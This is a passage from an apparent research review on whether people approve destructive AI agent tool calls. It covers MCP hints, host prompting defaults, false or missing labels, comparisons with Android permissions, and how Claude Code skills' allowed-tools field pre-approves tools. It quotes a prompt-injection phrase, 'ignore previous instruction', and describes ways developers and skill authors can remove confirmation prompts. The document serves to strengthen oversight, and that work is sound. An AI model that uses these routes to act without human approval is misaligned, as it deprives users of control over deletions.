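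Majeed and colleagues cite the chat application 5ire as an example of an application that asks before each call and lets the user answer "always", "never" or "only once". Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. Both can be right if the feature exists but is off by default, or if the developers changed the code between the two studies.

The samples also differ. Yao and colleagues mostly chose popular projects, while Majeed and colleagues included many smaller ones, and almost a third of the applications in the Majeed sample were tools for developers or for managing servers. Yao and colleagues' figure of 36% would have been higher if they had counted approval features that are off or limited to certain modes. Popular applications may therefore be more likely than the wider group to have an approval feature, but often have it turned off. Adding the 16 toolkits lowers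 Yao and colleagues' figure from 36% to 22%.

Majeed and colleagues also found that 77.2% of applications let users enable or disable servers or tools in advance, so a cautious user might be able to switch off delete_note and keep list_notes. The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was to offer this control and keep a log of activity, but never ask the user before a call. Another 20.0% had neither a way to disable tools nor an approval step, so the model can use every tool on a connected server.

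### Pairing each tool with each host

Whether a person sees a destructive call depends on both the server and the host, so Yao and colleagues combined their two sets of results. They paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen by default. They weighted the tools to represent the registry and counted every host equally.

Suppose the delete_note tool asks the user for approval through elicitation, but deletes the note anyway if the host doesn't support elicitation. Zed asks the user before the call reaches the server. Open WebUI doesn't ask, but it shows the user the server's question. Cline neither asks nor passes on the question, so the server deletes the note without anyone's approval.

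No one had to approve the call in 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications. The host required approval in 31.9%, and the server did in about 3%. Most of the remaining pairs involved Qwen Code. The 60.7% largely reflects the number of applications without an approval step, which is 16 of the 25, or 64%. Servers reduce the unapproved share by only about three percentage points.

The choice of hosts matters a lot for the same reason. Including the 16 toolkits raised the unapproved share to 74.9%. When Yao and colleagues instead added seven closed-source applications to the original 25, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share fell to 47.5%. A fall of that size means almost none of the pairs with the new applications were unapproved. However, the researchers relied on documentation for these products because they couldn't read the code.

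In the 60.7% figure, a chat application with few users counts as much as VS Code, and a tool that agents rarely call counts as much as one they call all day, apart from the weighting for the sample. The figure is therefore not the chance that a typical user's agent will delete something without asking. If most people use the large commercial products, the share for actual calls could be much lower. Users can also turn prompts off or save an approval, which would raise it.

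The models' strictness also affects the figure. The researchers estimate that a person would consider the effects of about 12% of the tools in the destructive group reversible or harmless. This barely changes the comparison between hosts, because most hosts treat all tools alike, but it means some of the unapproved calls would do no lasting damage.

### Prompting unless a tool is labelled safe

Yao and colleagues then estimated what would happen if every host asked before running a tool unless the tool's hints marked it as read-only or non-destructive. This rule matches the protocol's cautious defaults. The table shows the results for the 25 applications, along with two changes that involve elicitation. Each figure is a share of host–tool pairs.

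| Change | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses a destructive call | User is asked about a flagged tool that isn't destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Hosts ask unless a tool is labelled safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| All hosts pass on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Servers refuse destructive calls unless a person has answered | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

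If hosts asked for approval unless a tool was labelled safe, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Most of the improvement would come from hosts that now never ask. Developers wouldn't have to add any labels, because an unlabelled tool such as delete_note would trigger a prompt by default.

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that carry a read-only or non-destructive hint and whose servers don't ask the user either. Some of these hints may be correct, since a developer could rightly mark a tool that sends email as non-destructive under MCP's definition, while Yao and colleagues would still count it as destructive. They suggest that hosts could skip the prompt only for tools marked read-only, which would prompt the user in more of these cases. With the notes server, the user would then also have to approve create_note.

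The 5.4% covers only tools that the researchers' program flagged. When they added the destructive tools it missed, the unapproved share across all 41 hosts was at least 10.6%, compared with 77.3% under current defaults. The true figure could be higher because the program never found about half of the missed tools, so the researchers didn't know their hints. They assumed these tools had none and that hosts would ask about all of them.

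This rule would prompt users more often about harmless calls. The program flagged tools partly by the verbs in their names, so it would flag a tool called execute_search even if it only searched the user's notes. For flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to approve the call would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Developers could reduce these prompts by adding accurate read-only and non-destructive hints.

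However, this figure doesn't show how many more prompts a user would see in a day. It leaves out the tools that the program didn't flag, almost nine in ten of those it found. A list_notes tool without a read-only hint would also trigger a prompt under the new rule, and an agent may call it far more often than delete_note. The number of extra prompts would depend on which tools people use and how many of those have labels.

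The estimate also assumes that developers wouldn't change their labels if more applications used the hint. Developers now gain little by marking delete_note as safe, because few of these applications use it. If they all did, a false label would remove the prompt in every one. Yao and colleagues assumed honest servers, so their 5.4% describes labels that developers wrote when they had little reason to lie.

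### Why more elicitation would help less

If every host passed on servers' questions to users but nothing else changed, the unapproved share would fall only from 60.7% to 56.7%. Eleven of the 16 applications without an approval step don't currently pass these questions on, but most servers don't ask any. The pairing figures imply that only about a tenth of the flagged destructive tools would ask the user through elicitation, even with a host that supports it.

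Servers could instead refuse every destructive call that a person hasn't confirmed. But 71.0% of the pairs with applications would then end in a refusal, because most hosts can't pass the server's confirmation request to the user. A user who wanted to delete an old note, for example, often couldn't do so through the agent.

In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the user would approve the action when the host asked, but the server would still refuse it because it cannot detect that approval. Today, the same problem can make users confirm an action twice. QGIS (2026), an open-source mapping project, hosts a changelog for a plugin that lets agents control its software. In version 0.11.0, the plugin's developer turned off the server's own confirmation by default because users were getting two prompts for each destructive action.

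That developer expected hosts to ask users for confirmation, according to the project's instructions as Yao and colleagues quote them. The change removes a redundant prompt in hosts that do so, but it removes the only prompt in Goose and Open WebUI, which pass on servers' questions but don't ask any of their own.

Yao and colleagues propose letting a host declare that it gets human approval, so that a server would need to refuse a call only when nobody had been asked to approve it. The server would have to trust this declaration, much as hosts now have to trust servers' hints. The host would also have to make the declaration for each call, since a host that normally asks for approval may skip the prompt if the user once clicked "always allow".

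## How many labels are missing or wrong

If more hosts followed the hints, the effect on human review would depend on how many tools have hints and how many of those hints are true. Across several samples, researchers found that the share of tools without hints ranged from 26% to more than 80%. There is much less evidence on how many hints are false.

### Tools without annotations

Afsar drew 400 local servers at random from npm, a large public store of JavaScript packages. Of these, 195 started. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no hints.

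Of the 194 servers in this sample with at least one tool, 72 had hints on every tool and the other 122 had none. An earlier run had found four partly labelled servers among 214, and Afsar could not explain the difference. If the notes server is unlabelled, like most in the sample, a host can't use hints to tell list_notes from delete_note.

This pattern also makes the 58.8% less precise than a sample of 2,766 tools suggests, because one large server can change it substantially. The largest server had 300 tools, so if its developer had made the opposite choice, the figure would have changed by almost 11 percentage points.

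Afsar had previously run the same test on 24 hand-picked servers. Sixteen started, and only 41.5% of their 200 tools lacked hints. Hand-picked samples tend to include many reference servers, the example implementations that accompany the protocol. These usually have annotations, since developers write them for others to copy and so have more reason to fill in optional fields. Sixteen servers are too few to measure the gap exactly, but the 41.5% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole registry.

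Choosing servers by popularity can have the opposite effect. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for MCP servers, ranked them by stars and kept 100 after screening. Only 325 of the servers' 1,856 tools had annotations. Some popular projects may have been built before annotations became part of the protocol in March 2025, and their developers may never have added them.

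Servers that run on a developer's own machines and answer over the internet have more labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, contacted all 9,234 such servers in the registry in July and received tool lists from 4,838. Of the 98,291 tools listed, 26.0% had no hints. However, one publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on each. Excluding that publisher, 47.2% of tools had no hints.

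| Sample | Tools | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Afsar, hand-picked servers | 200 | 41.5% |
| Afsar, random local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues, popular GitHub servers | 1,856 | 82.5% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |

The figures for local servers (58.8%) and remote servers (47.2%) are probably the most useful to someone choosing a server from the registry. Neither applies to Anthropic's or OpenAI's directory, where a missing hint can block a submission.

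A hint can also be present but uninformative. Most of the large publisher's tools are marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. If a template produced these hints, one mistake in it could put the same false hint on thousands of tools. Across the whole census, 65.8% of tools set destructiveHint, but most of those are also marked read-only, which makes destructiveHint meaningless. Only 3.1% of all tools are marked destructive.

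That share looks low. Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 repositories and classified 319 of 1,519 (21%) as destructive. They used a broader definition than the protocol's and studied source code instead of running servers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a gap this wide suggests that many destructive tools carry no destructive hint.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

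A tool's written description, like its hints, can be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. The tools came from 2,214 Python servers that a 2025 study had collected from several marketplaces.

Their program first gathers the tool's name, input format and description, which are what the model would see. It then collects the tool's code, including the helper functions it calls, up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as web requests. One prompt asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description is consistent with the code, and another asks whether it is inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt has Claude weigh both arguments and decide.

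The program found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of the 17,030 it could compare. Most of the tools it couldn't compare had no description. Thirty-five percent of servers had at least one inconsistent tool, but 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60% of the cases.

Two people checked 200 tools the program had flagged as inconsistent and 200 it had passed, and found eight false alarms and five missed cases. The program caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in this sample, or 97%, but that overstates its success across the full collection, where it passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. If 2.5% of the tools it passed there were also inconsistent, it missed about 380. Correcting for both kinds of error would put the true rate of inconsistency at roughly 13% of the tools compared, though the estimate of missed tools rests on only five cases.

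The model found 47% of the inconsistent tools in the checked sample when given only the prompt about consistency. With only the prompt about inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were actually consistent. A directory that asks a model to confirm that each description looks right could therefore miss about half of the wrong ones.

General security scanners did worse. Agent Scan, designed for agent tools, flagged 50 of the 197, and Semgrep, a common code scanner, flagged five. The comparison favours the researchers' own program because they drew half of the sample from tools it had already flagged. Even so, a security scan is a poor substitute for checking whether a description is true.

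### What the descriptions left out

Three quarters of the inconsistencies were about the tool's purpose. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the code could do. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

The other 24.8% were side effects that the description didn't mention, such as changing files or settings, sending data elsewhere, or using a lot of computing power. That is about 470 tools, or 2.8% of those compared. The program assigned each tool to one main type, so some tools in the larger group had hidden side effects too.

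The table lists four of the real cases. The last column shows which hint would have warned a host if the developer had set it correctly.

| Description | What the code does | Hint that would warn a host |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a message | Adds a secret key from the server's settings to the reply | None |
| Converts a local PDF to text | Uploads the PDF to an outside service | openWorldHint: true |
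| Runs database queries safely | Runs any database command and saves the changes | destructiveHint: true |
| Submits an order to an exchange after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking | destructiveHint: true, under OpenAI's guidelines |

In the last case, a user who read the description might turn off the host's own prompts, believing the server would prompt them before placing an order.

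Developers can produce such mismatches without bad intentions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues point to code that changes while its description stays the same, and to descriptions of features that the developer planned but never built. The Python software kit copies a tool's description from a comment in the code, so the tool has no description if the developer didn't write the comment. This may explain many of the missing descriptions.

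### Has anyone checked the annotations?

A tool's description and its annotation can be wrong independently of each other. The model reads the description when it chooses a tool, while a host may use the annotation to decide whether to ask the user. For example, delete_note could have the correct description "Permanently delete one note" with a wrong read-only hint, or the wrong description "Tidy up notes" with a correct destructive hint. The program built by Shi, Zhang and colleagues could flag the second version but would pass the first, because it doesn't check annotations.

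So the 9.93% figure doesn't measure how often hints are wrong. A tool that claims to search local and cloud files but searches only local ones is read-only either way. The message tool that reveals a secret key could also have an accurate read-only hint, since it changes nothing.

No large study seems to have compared hints with code for tools in general. Trofimov and Novikov recorded the hints that servers sent but didn't call any of the tools. Li and Gao studied 67,057 servers but didn't examine annotations or classify tools as safe or unsafe. They searched descriptions for phrases like "ignore previous instruction" and for tags meant to catch a model's attention. This search would miss a plain false sentence such as "This tool only reads notes". Most of the 18 servers they flagged were deliberate demonstrations of an attack.

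The closest thing to a direct measure of wrong labels comes from Yao and colleagues, who found that 5.4% of the destructive tools their program flagged had a safe hint and no confirmation from the server. Including the destructive tools the program missed raises the share to at least 10.6%. Some of those hints may not be false, and the figures leave out harmless tools with a needless destructive hint because the researchers weren't looking for them.

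Researchers could study this directly by giving a model each tool's hints and code, asking it both whether they match and whether they conflict, and having people check a sample. They would first have to choose how to define each hint, since the same hint on a tool that sends email can be right under one company's definition and wrong under another's.

### A hundred destructive tools

Missing and false labels have different effects, which depend on how the host treats a tool with no hints. For example, a cautious host might prompt the user before running a destructive tool unless a hint marks it as read-only or non-destructive. A permissive host might prompt the user only if a hint marks the tool as destructive, much as Codex CLI once did.

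If 60 of 100 tools have no hints, 10 have a false safe hint, and 30 have an accurate destructive hint, the cautious host requests human review for 90 tools and the permissive host for 30. In general, if M tools have no hints, F have a false safe hint, and the rest have an accurate destructive hint, the cautious host requests review for 100 − F tools and the permissive host for 100 − F − M.

These rates are assumptions based on the estimate by Yao and colleagues that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation from the server. The split of those 70 tools into 60 and 10 is a guess based on their figure of at least 10.6% for safe hints, and the remaining 30 tools may not all have accurate hints. The example also assumes that no server prompts the user for confirmation and that no user has saved an approval.

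The other rows in the table show what would happen if developers changed their labels. All the rates in it are assumed.

| Assumed situation | No hints | False safe hint | Honest hint | Cautious host asks about | Permissive host asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Half of the unlabelled tools gain honest hints | 30 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| All of the unlabelled tools gain honest hints | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
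| Half of the unlabelled tools gain false safe hints | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Getting developers to label their destructive tools would help users of the permissive host a great deal but wouldn't change the cautious host's number. Only false hints lower that number, so the cautious host's users would benefit more from checks on whether safe hints are true.

The cautious host's drawback is that it prompts for many harmless tools. In the remote servers that Trofimov and Novikov surveyed, excluding the largest publisher, 3.2% of tools had a hint marking them as destructive and 47.2% had no hints. Out of 100 ordinary tools, the permissive host would prompt for roughly three and the cautious host for at least 50. Both percentages were measured, but they are shares of tools rather than of calls.

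Developers tend to label all of their tools or none, so the extra prompts would also be unevenly spread. Someone with a fully labelled notes server would see a prompt for delete_note but not for list_notes, while someone with an unlabelled one would see a prompt for every tool and might well decide to trust the whole server just to stop the prompts.

### What a developer gains from a safe label

Developers hear from users who dislike confirmation prompts, and some developers dislike them too. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a builder wanted to stop ChatGPT from asking for confirmation each time a custom GPT sent data to an outside service. Others complained that the prompts made voice conversations unusable. The builder found that setting x-openai-isConsequential to false solved the problem. One person called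 the fix "a game changer", and another confirmed that it worked for a POST request, which ChatGPT treats as consequential by default.

People in the thread chose the value to turn off the prompt, although the label is meant to describe the action. Nobody discussed whether the actions really were inconsequential. The labels aren't necessarily false, since some of these actions may have been harmless, and at least one person was talking about GPTs they already trusted. A handful of posts also isn't enough to tell how common this is.

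Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a similar attitude among developers of autonomous agents, who see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes to limit damage instead. Large companies, by contrast, want more annotations than the protocol now has.

The developer has a continuing reason to correct an over-cautious label, but much less reason to correct one that is too lenient, unless a note disappears and someone complains. If the developer marks list_notes as destructive, a directory is unlikely to object strongly, although OpenAI's rule against inaccurate hints could apply. But in a host that uses the hint, users would have to approve a harmless call again and again, and they might blame the notes server or switch to a competitor's.

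These incentives depend on how the host treats missing hints. The permissive host prompts for tools honestly labelled destructive but not for unlabelled ones, so more tools will probably stay unlabelled. The cautious host prompts for both, so an honest destructive hint adds no extra prompts.

However, the cautious rule gives a developer who wants no prompts for delete_note a reason to add a false safe hint, whereas under the permissive rule the developer can leave the hint out. If half of the unlabelled destructive tools gained false safe hints, the cautious host would ask about 60 tools instead of 90 (last row of the table), which is still twice as many as the permissive host. A false hint is also easier to act against than a missing one, because a reviewer can show that it is wrong by testing the tool.

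## What phone permissions showed about risk tiers and prompts

Android, Google's phone operating system, ranks app permissions by risk. The rank determines whether the user sees a prompt, and Google's app store also uses it to help decide which apps face extra rules and review. Since 2011, researchers have measured how the system works in practice, so its weak points are better documented than those of agent tools.

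### Who decides what is dangerous

By default, an Android app can open only its own files. To do more, it usually needs permissions, which the developer lists in a file packaged with the app. Google's *Permissions on Android* describes four protection levels, which determine how an app gets a permission.

| Protection level | What it covers | How an app gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low-risk actions, such as changing the wallpaper | Automatically at installation |
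| Dangerous | Private data and riskier actions, such as reading contacts or using the microphone | The user agrees to a prompt |
| Signature | Services such as autofill | The app carries the same signing certificate as the app or system that defines the permission |
| Special | Powerful actions, such as drawing over other apps | The user switches it on in the phone's settings |

The developer chooses which permissions to request, but the platform sets their levels. For example, a notes app can't record voice memos unless its developer requests the microphone permission, and the developer can't reclassify that permission as normal to avoid the prompt.

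### From one long list to separate prompts

Before Android 6.0, users installing an app had to accept its whole list of dangerous permissions or cancel the installation. Since Android 6.0, apps have had to ask for these permissions while running. Google advises developers to wait until the user wants the feature. For example, a notes app should request the microphone only after the user presses record. Android 10 introduced prompts that let the user allow access always, only while using the app, or not at all.

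Android also groups related permissions to reduce the number of prompts. For example, sending and receiving text messages might belong to the same group, so one answer could cover both. According to the Android Open Source Project, phone makers can add their own permissions to a group but can't move Android's standard ones, and compatibility tests check the grouping.

Permission groups make the user's decision less precise. The settings screen typically shows a whole group as allowed as long as an app has any permission in it, so an app can give up one permission without any visible change. VS Code's option to trust a whole server is similarly imprecise, and a server's tools may have only their developer in common, whereas Android's groups contain permissions that Android's designers consider related.

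### Apps that asked for too much

In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) tested whether developers requested only the permissions they needed. Google's documentation listed permission requirements for just 78 functions, six of them incorrectly, so the researchers ran the system's functions in a modified copy of Android 2.2 and recorded every permission check. They found 1,259 functions that needed permission. They then built a program, Stowaway, that compared the functions an app used with the permissions it requested.

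The researchers ran Stowaway on 940 apps, most of them popular. In 40 apps that they also checked by hand, Stowaway reported 42 unnecessary permissions, 39 of them correctly. It flagged 323 (35.8%) of the other 900 apps. Stowaway couldn't fully trace the code of 105 apps. Leaving those out and allowing for false alarms lowers the share to about 30%.

Most of these developers seem to have requested extra permissions out of confusion. More than half of the flagged apps with fully traced code had only one extra permission. Of the apps that requested the camera unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which takes the picture itself. Five apps requested a permission that didn't exist but that Google's documentation mentioned. Developers also had a reason to request too many permissions at the start, because Android didn't automatically install updates that added permissions. Chrome's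 rule for extension updates creates a similar incentive.

Enforcement helps explain why developers erred toward requesting too many permissions. A missing permission makes a feature fail, probably during testing, while an unnecessary one only lengthens the list of warnings and increases the damage if someone exploits a bug. A false MCP hint doesn't make the tool fail, so testing delete_note won't reveal it.

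### Screens that few people read

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the installation screens that Android used at the time. The researchers surveyed 308 users online and observed another 25 in person. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. The observations gave almost the same result, even though people often exaggerate their caution in surveys. Of the 24 people who installed an app while the researchers watched, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten had never noticed them.

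People could read the screen and still misunderstand it. The survey asked each of 302 people what three permissions allowed, and only eight answered all three questions correctly. About half of all answers included at least one correct choice, but people often thought a permission covered more or less than it did.

The large category headings on the screen caused some of the confusion. Android put the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money". When asked what this permission allowed, 30 people correctly chose placing calls, but 27 chose charging purchases to a credit card. In the interviews, 29% of people's descriptions of permissions were too broad, and the researchers could trace all but three of those to a heading. One person thought an app with access to "Personal Information" could read passwords, but the permission covered only contacts.

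People also struggled to work out what an app couldn't do. The researchers asked the 25 interviewees whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Only nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Android apps needed a separate permission to send texts, but users had to know that permission existed before they could conclude anything from its absence.

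Android's designers chose to ask for permissions at installation partly because they feared that frequent prompts would teach people to press "OK" automatically. Felt and colleagues found that most people dismissed the installation screen in the same way. They still saw some value in the screens, because a small group of users read and understood them and could warn others in reviews. They recommended hiding low-risk permissions and describing risks instead of technical resources.

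### When people would have refused

Prompts at the moment of use give people more information, but apps use their permissions far too often for Android to ask every time. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use for a week. The phones recorded 27 million permission checks, more than 100,000 per person per day. The researchers focused on 12 permissions that Felt and others had recommended for run-time prompts, including those for location, browsing history and text messages. If Android had prompted only when one of these checks gave an app sensitive data, each person would still have seen about 5,100 prompts a day, or one every 17 seconds.

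The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of the 12 permissions. At the end of the week, the researchers showed people the screenshots, told them which data the app had accessed, and asked if they would have blocked the request. People would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. Their most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data for what it was doing. They considered the data too private in about a third of the requests they would have blocked.

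People would have blocked 29% of requests from an app visible on the screen, compared with 43% from one running in the background. Three quarters of all permission checks happened when the user had no sign that the app was running.

Wijesekera and colleagues then built statistical models to predict which requests people would block. While the phone's screen was on, the best model used the person, the app and whether the app was visible. Adding the type of permission made the model worse on both measures used to compare models, which penalise unnecessary detail. With the screen off, adding the type of permission improved the model on one measure but not the other.

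The study's results suggest that a risk tier can narrow down which requests might need a prompt, but that context is a better guide to which of those a person would refuse. All 12 permissions had already been singled out as risky, so the study compared requests within the top tier and left out permissions such as changing the wallpaper. It therefore doesn't show that risk tiers are useless. The sample was also small, at 36 people, and the researchers asked them after the fact what they would have done.

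Asking only the first time doesn't solve the problem, because someone may allow access while using an app and not expect it to continue in the background. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed a system that learns when the context has changed and asks again only then. The "Always allow" buttons on agent tools have the same problem. A user who permanently approves delete_note while clearing out old notes has also approved it for later tasks in which they wouldn't expect anything to be deleted.

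### A label that leads to a prompt and an audit

Google Play uses Android's protection levels in its rules. Its policy *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* defines a permission as "restricted" if Android classes it as dangerous, special or signature, or if the policy itself lists it. Developers must respect a user's refusal of any restricted permission and make a reasonable effort to offer an alternative. For some permissions, they must also justify the request to Google before they can publish the app.

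The rules for text messages and call logs are among the strictest. An app normally has to be the phone's default app for texts or calls, or its default assistant, before it can request these permissions. *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* (Bankhead, January 2019) announced that Google would remove apps that requested them without a declaration form.

Google's *Declare permissions for your app* sets out the procedure. When the developer uploads an app, Google Play reads the permissions from the app itself and displays the form if the app needs one. The developer selects the app's main purpose from a list of supported uses and supplies a video, plus a test account if users have to sign in. The Google Play team then carries out an extended review that can take several weeks. MacSurfer's *Leave your "Google and Privacy" jokes in the comments*, an article on the policy's introduction, described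 this review as approval by a person.

According to Google, a developer who removes the sensitive permissions can publish the new version within several hours. The permissions therefore determine whether the extended review happens. This is close to a test of changing only a label, but removing the permissions also removes the app's access to the messages.

Android also enforces the store's decision on the phone. It treats text-message and call-log permissions as "hard-restricted", which means an app can't get them unless they are on an approved list for that app. The store can add them to the list when it installs the app, but users can't. Even an approved app normally has to ask the user, so the same permission leads to both an audit before publication and a prompt on the phone.

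The permission triggers the review, but the outcome depends on what the app is for. Google may allow a budgeting app to read text messages to track spending, but not a predictive keyboard or a call recorder. Approved uses also change. Google once allowed apps to read the call log to verify an account by phone call, but later withdrew that use. If a developer changes how an app uses these permissions, Google requires a new declaration, even if the permissions stay the same.

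Google is extending this approach. Guyot (2026) reported in *Android 17* that, from 27 January 2027, developers will have to justify the broadest access to a user's location. A new policy on contacts takes effect the same day. Apps that need only a few contacts must use a system screen where the user picks them, while those that need the full list must submit a declaration (The Hacker News, 2026). In both cases, Google offers narrower access first and applies extra scrutiny to developers who say they need more.

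One Google Play rule does rely on a label from the developer. Android's accessibility features let an app read and operate other apps, which can help people with disabilities. An app that sets isAccessibilityTool to true is exempt from the disclosure and consent that Google otherwise requires. This gives developers a reason to set it falsely, as with a read-only hint. Google's policy, rather than the phone's permission system, limits the label to apps designed to help people with disabilities.

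### Privacy labels that developers write

Android's permissions control which data an app can reach, but not everything the app does with it afterwards. If a user lets a notes app read their contacts, the app might use them to share a note, or it might send them to an advertiser. Apple introduced privacy labels in its app store in 2020 to tell users about such practices, and Google followed in 2022 with its Data Safety section. Developers fill in both labels themselves.

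App privacy labels are often inaccurate. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps, which found that 81% misrepresented their data practices in the Data Safety section. It also cites research on Apple's labels that found apps sending data they hadn't disclosed. Some developers may make honest mistakes, because Google's definitions are abstract and developers lack tools to identify all the data their apps collect.

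The newest large study, *Disclosure Divergence* by Khatun, Bello and two co-authors (2026), compared the labels of 6,051 Android apps with their privacy policies. A language model extracted each policy's statements about 14 kinds of data, and the researchers checked its output for 100 apps. The label and the policy didn't match for about 33% of disclosures on data collection and 31% of those on data sharing. In most of these mismatches, the label left out something that was in the policy.

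More than 90% of the apps had at least one mismatch, but that figure sounds worse than it is because each app had 28 entries that could mismatch, one for collecting and one for sharing each of 14 kinds of data. If the model had misread just 5% of the entries at random, about three quarters of the apps would have shown a false mismatch. The one-third figures are more informative but also have limits. A policy may mention data that the app never collects, perhaps because a lawyer wanted to cover every possibility. When a policy mentioned sharing only in general terms, the researchers assumed that it covered all the data the app collected, which could add mismatches.

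Khatun and Bello also compared each developer's label with the same developer's policy, not with the app's behaviour, so the two could agree and both be wrong. The 81% figure is closer to a measure of false labels, but neither number measures the error rate of MCP's hints.

### Which of these MCP's hints resemble

MCP's hints work more like privacy labels than like Android's protection levels, although the hints and the protection levels both separate safer actions from riskier ones.

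| Label | Who describes the software | Who ranks the risk | What happens if the description leaves something out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android permission | Developer | Android | The phone blocks the action |
| Privacy label | Developer | Nobody | The app works as before |
| MCP hint | Developer | Developer | The tool works as before |

The difference comes from where the action takes place. An Android app has to request the user's contacts through the operating system, which can block the request. When a host forwards a call to delete_note, the server deletes the note on a machine the host doesn't control. The host can block the call, but it can't prevent the deletion after forwarding it, just as a phone can't control what a company does with contacts the company has already received.

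Android also has a fixed list of permissions to rank. Android 2.2 had 134, while Pouryousef and colleagues found more than a million MCP tools, each with a definition written by its developer. No company could rank all those tools by hand and keep the ranking up to date.

MCP could still divide the work between developer and platform as Android does. Developers could choose from a short list of effects, such as "deletes data" or "sends a message to someone else", and each host could decide which effects need a prompt. The developer of schedule_meeting would then state that the tool adds an event and emails the guests, without deciding whether an invitation counts as destructive. Developers would no longer have to choose between three companies' definitions of risk, though a dishonest developer could still leave an effect out.

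## Skills and plugins, which bundle instructions and code

A list of effects such as "deletes data" could describe most MCP tools, because each tool usually does one thing. The list would be harder to apply to a skill, which is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A skill's effects depend on how the agent follows the instructions and which other tools the agent has. Developers often distribute skills in plugins, sometimes together with MCP servers.

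### Inside a skill folder

Anthropic published the skill format as an open standard. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, every skill needs a file named SKILL.md, which has a header of labelled fields followed by instructions in ordinary text. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. A skill for clearing out old notes in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might look like this:

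```yaml
---
name: tidy-notes
description: Tidies up old notes. Use when the user wants fewer notes.
allowed-tools: Bash(${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}/scripts/tidy.py *)
---

List the user's notes. For each one older than a year, run
`${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}/scripts/tidy.py <note-id>`.
```

At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each skill. It loads the rest of SKILL.md when a task seems to match the description, and opens or runs the other files only when it needs them.

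Suppose tidy.py permanently deletes a note. This isn't stated in SKILL.md, and no field in the format requires the author to state it. The six standard fields cover the skill's name, description, licence, compatibility, free-form metadata and pre-approved tools. None corresponds to MCP's read-only or destructive hints. An author could add "destructive: true" to the metadata, but Claude Code ignores that field.

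A new field for such hints would not solve the problem, because a skill can cause a deletion without containing any code. It could include an instruction to call delete_note on the notes server. If the user chose "Always allow" for that tool before installing the skill, the agent could then delete notes without asking. In Claude Code, the skill's instructions also stay in the conversation after the agent finishes the task, so they may affect how it handles later requests.

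Scripts bypass tool labels in a different way. The agent runs tidy.py through a general command tool, so the host receives a command to start a script rather than a call to a tool with a destructive hint.

### How an author can remove prompts

The allowed-tools field directly affects approval. According to the specification, it lists pre-approved tools, but it is experimental and support for it varies. Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" when it was new.

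According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the field lets Claude Code use the listed tools without asking during the turn that invokes the skill, and the permission ends when the user sends another message. In the example, `${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}` stands for the skill's folder, so the header approves exactly the command that the instructions tell Claude to run. Claude could delete fifty old notes in one turn without asking the user about any of them.

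The field's name is misleading, because Claude can still use every unlisted tool under the user's normal settings. To take tools away, the author has to use a separate field, disallowed-tools, which is part of Claude Code but not the shared format.

By default, Claude can also load a skill without the user naming it. The skill's author therefore writes both the description that helps Claude decide when to load tidy-notes and the list that removes prompts once it loads. Claude Code may ask the user before loading some skills, since Anthropic describes rules for approving a skill without a prompt. But the user would then be approving the whole skill, not each deletion.

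A skill can also include commands that Claude Code runs before Claude sees the instructions, for example to insert a list of recent changes to the user's code. Claude Code never asks the user to approve these commands while it prepares the skill. In most modes, it cancels the skill if a command doesn't already have permission, but the skill's author can grant that permission through allowed-tools.

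The allowed-tools field takes effect even in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Someone who downloads a code repository may therefore get a skill that pre-approves tools, and Anthropic advises people to check the field before running Claude Code there. A user's own rules to deny a tool or always ask about it still take priority. An organisation can also make Claude Code ignore the field in personal and project skills, so that the organisation's rules and the normal prompts apply to those calls.

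Other hosts treat the field differently:

| Host | Effect of allowed-tools |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Approves the listed tools for one turn |
| GitHub Copilot | Lets Copilot use the listed tools without asking each time |
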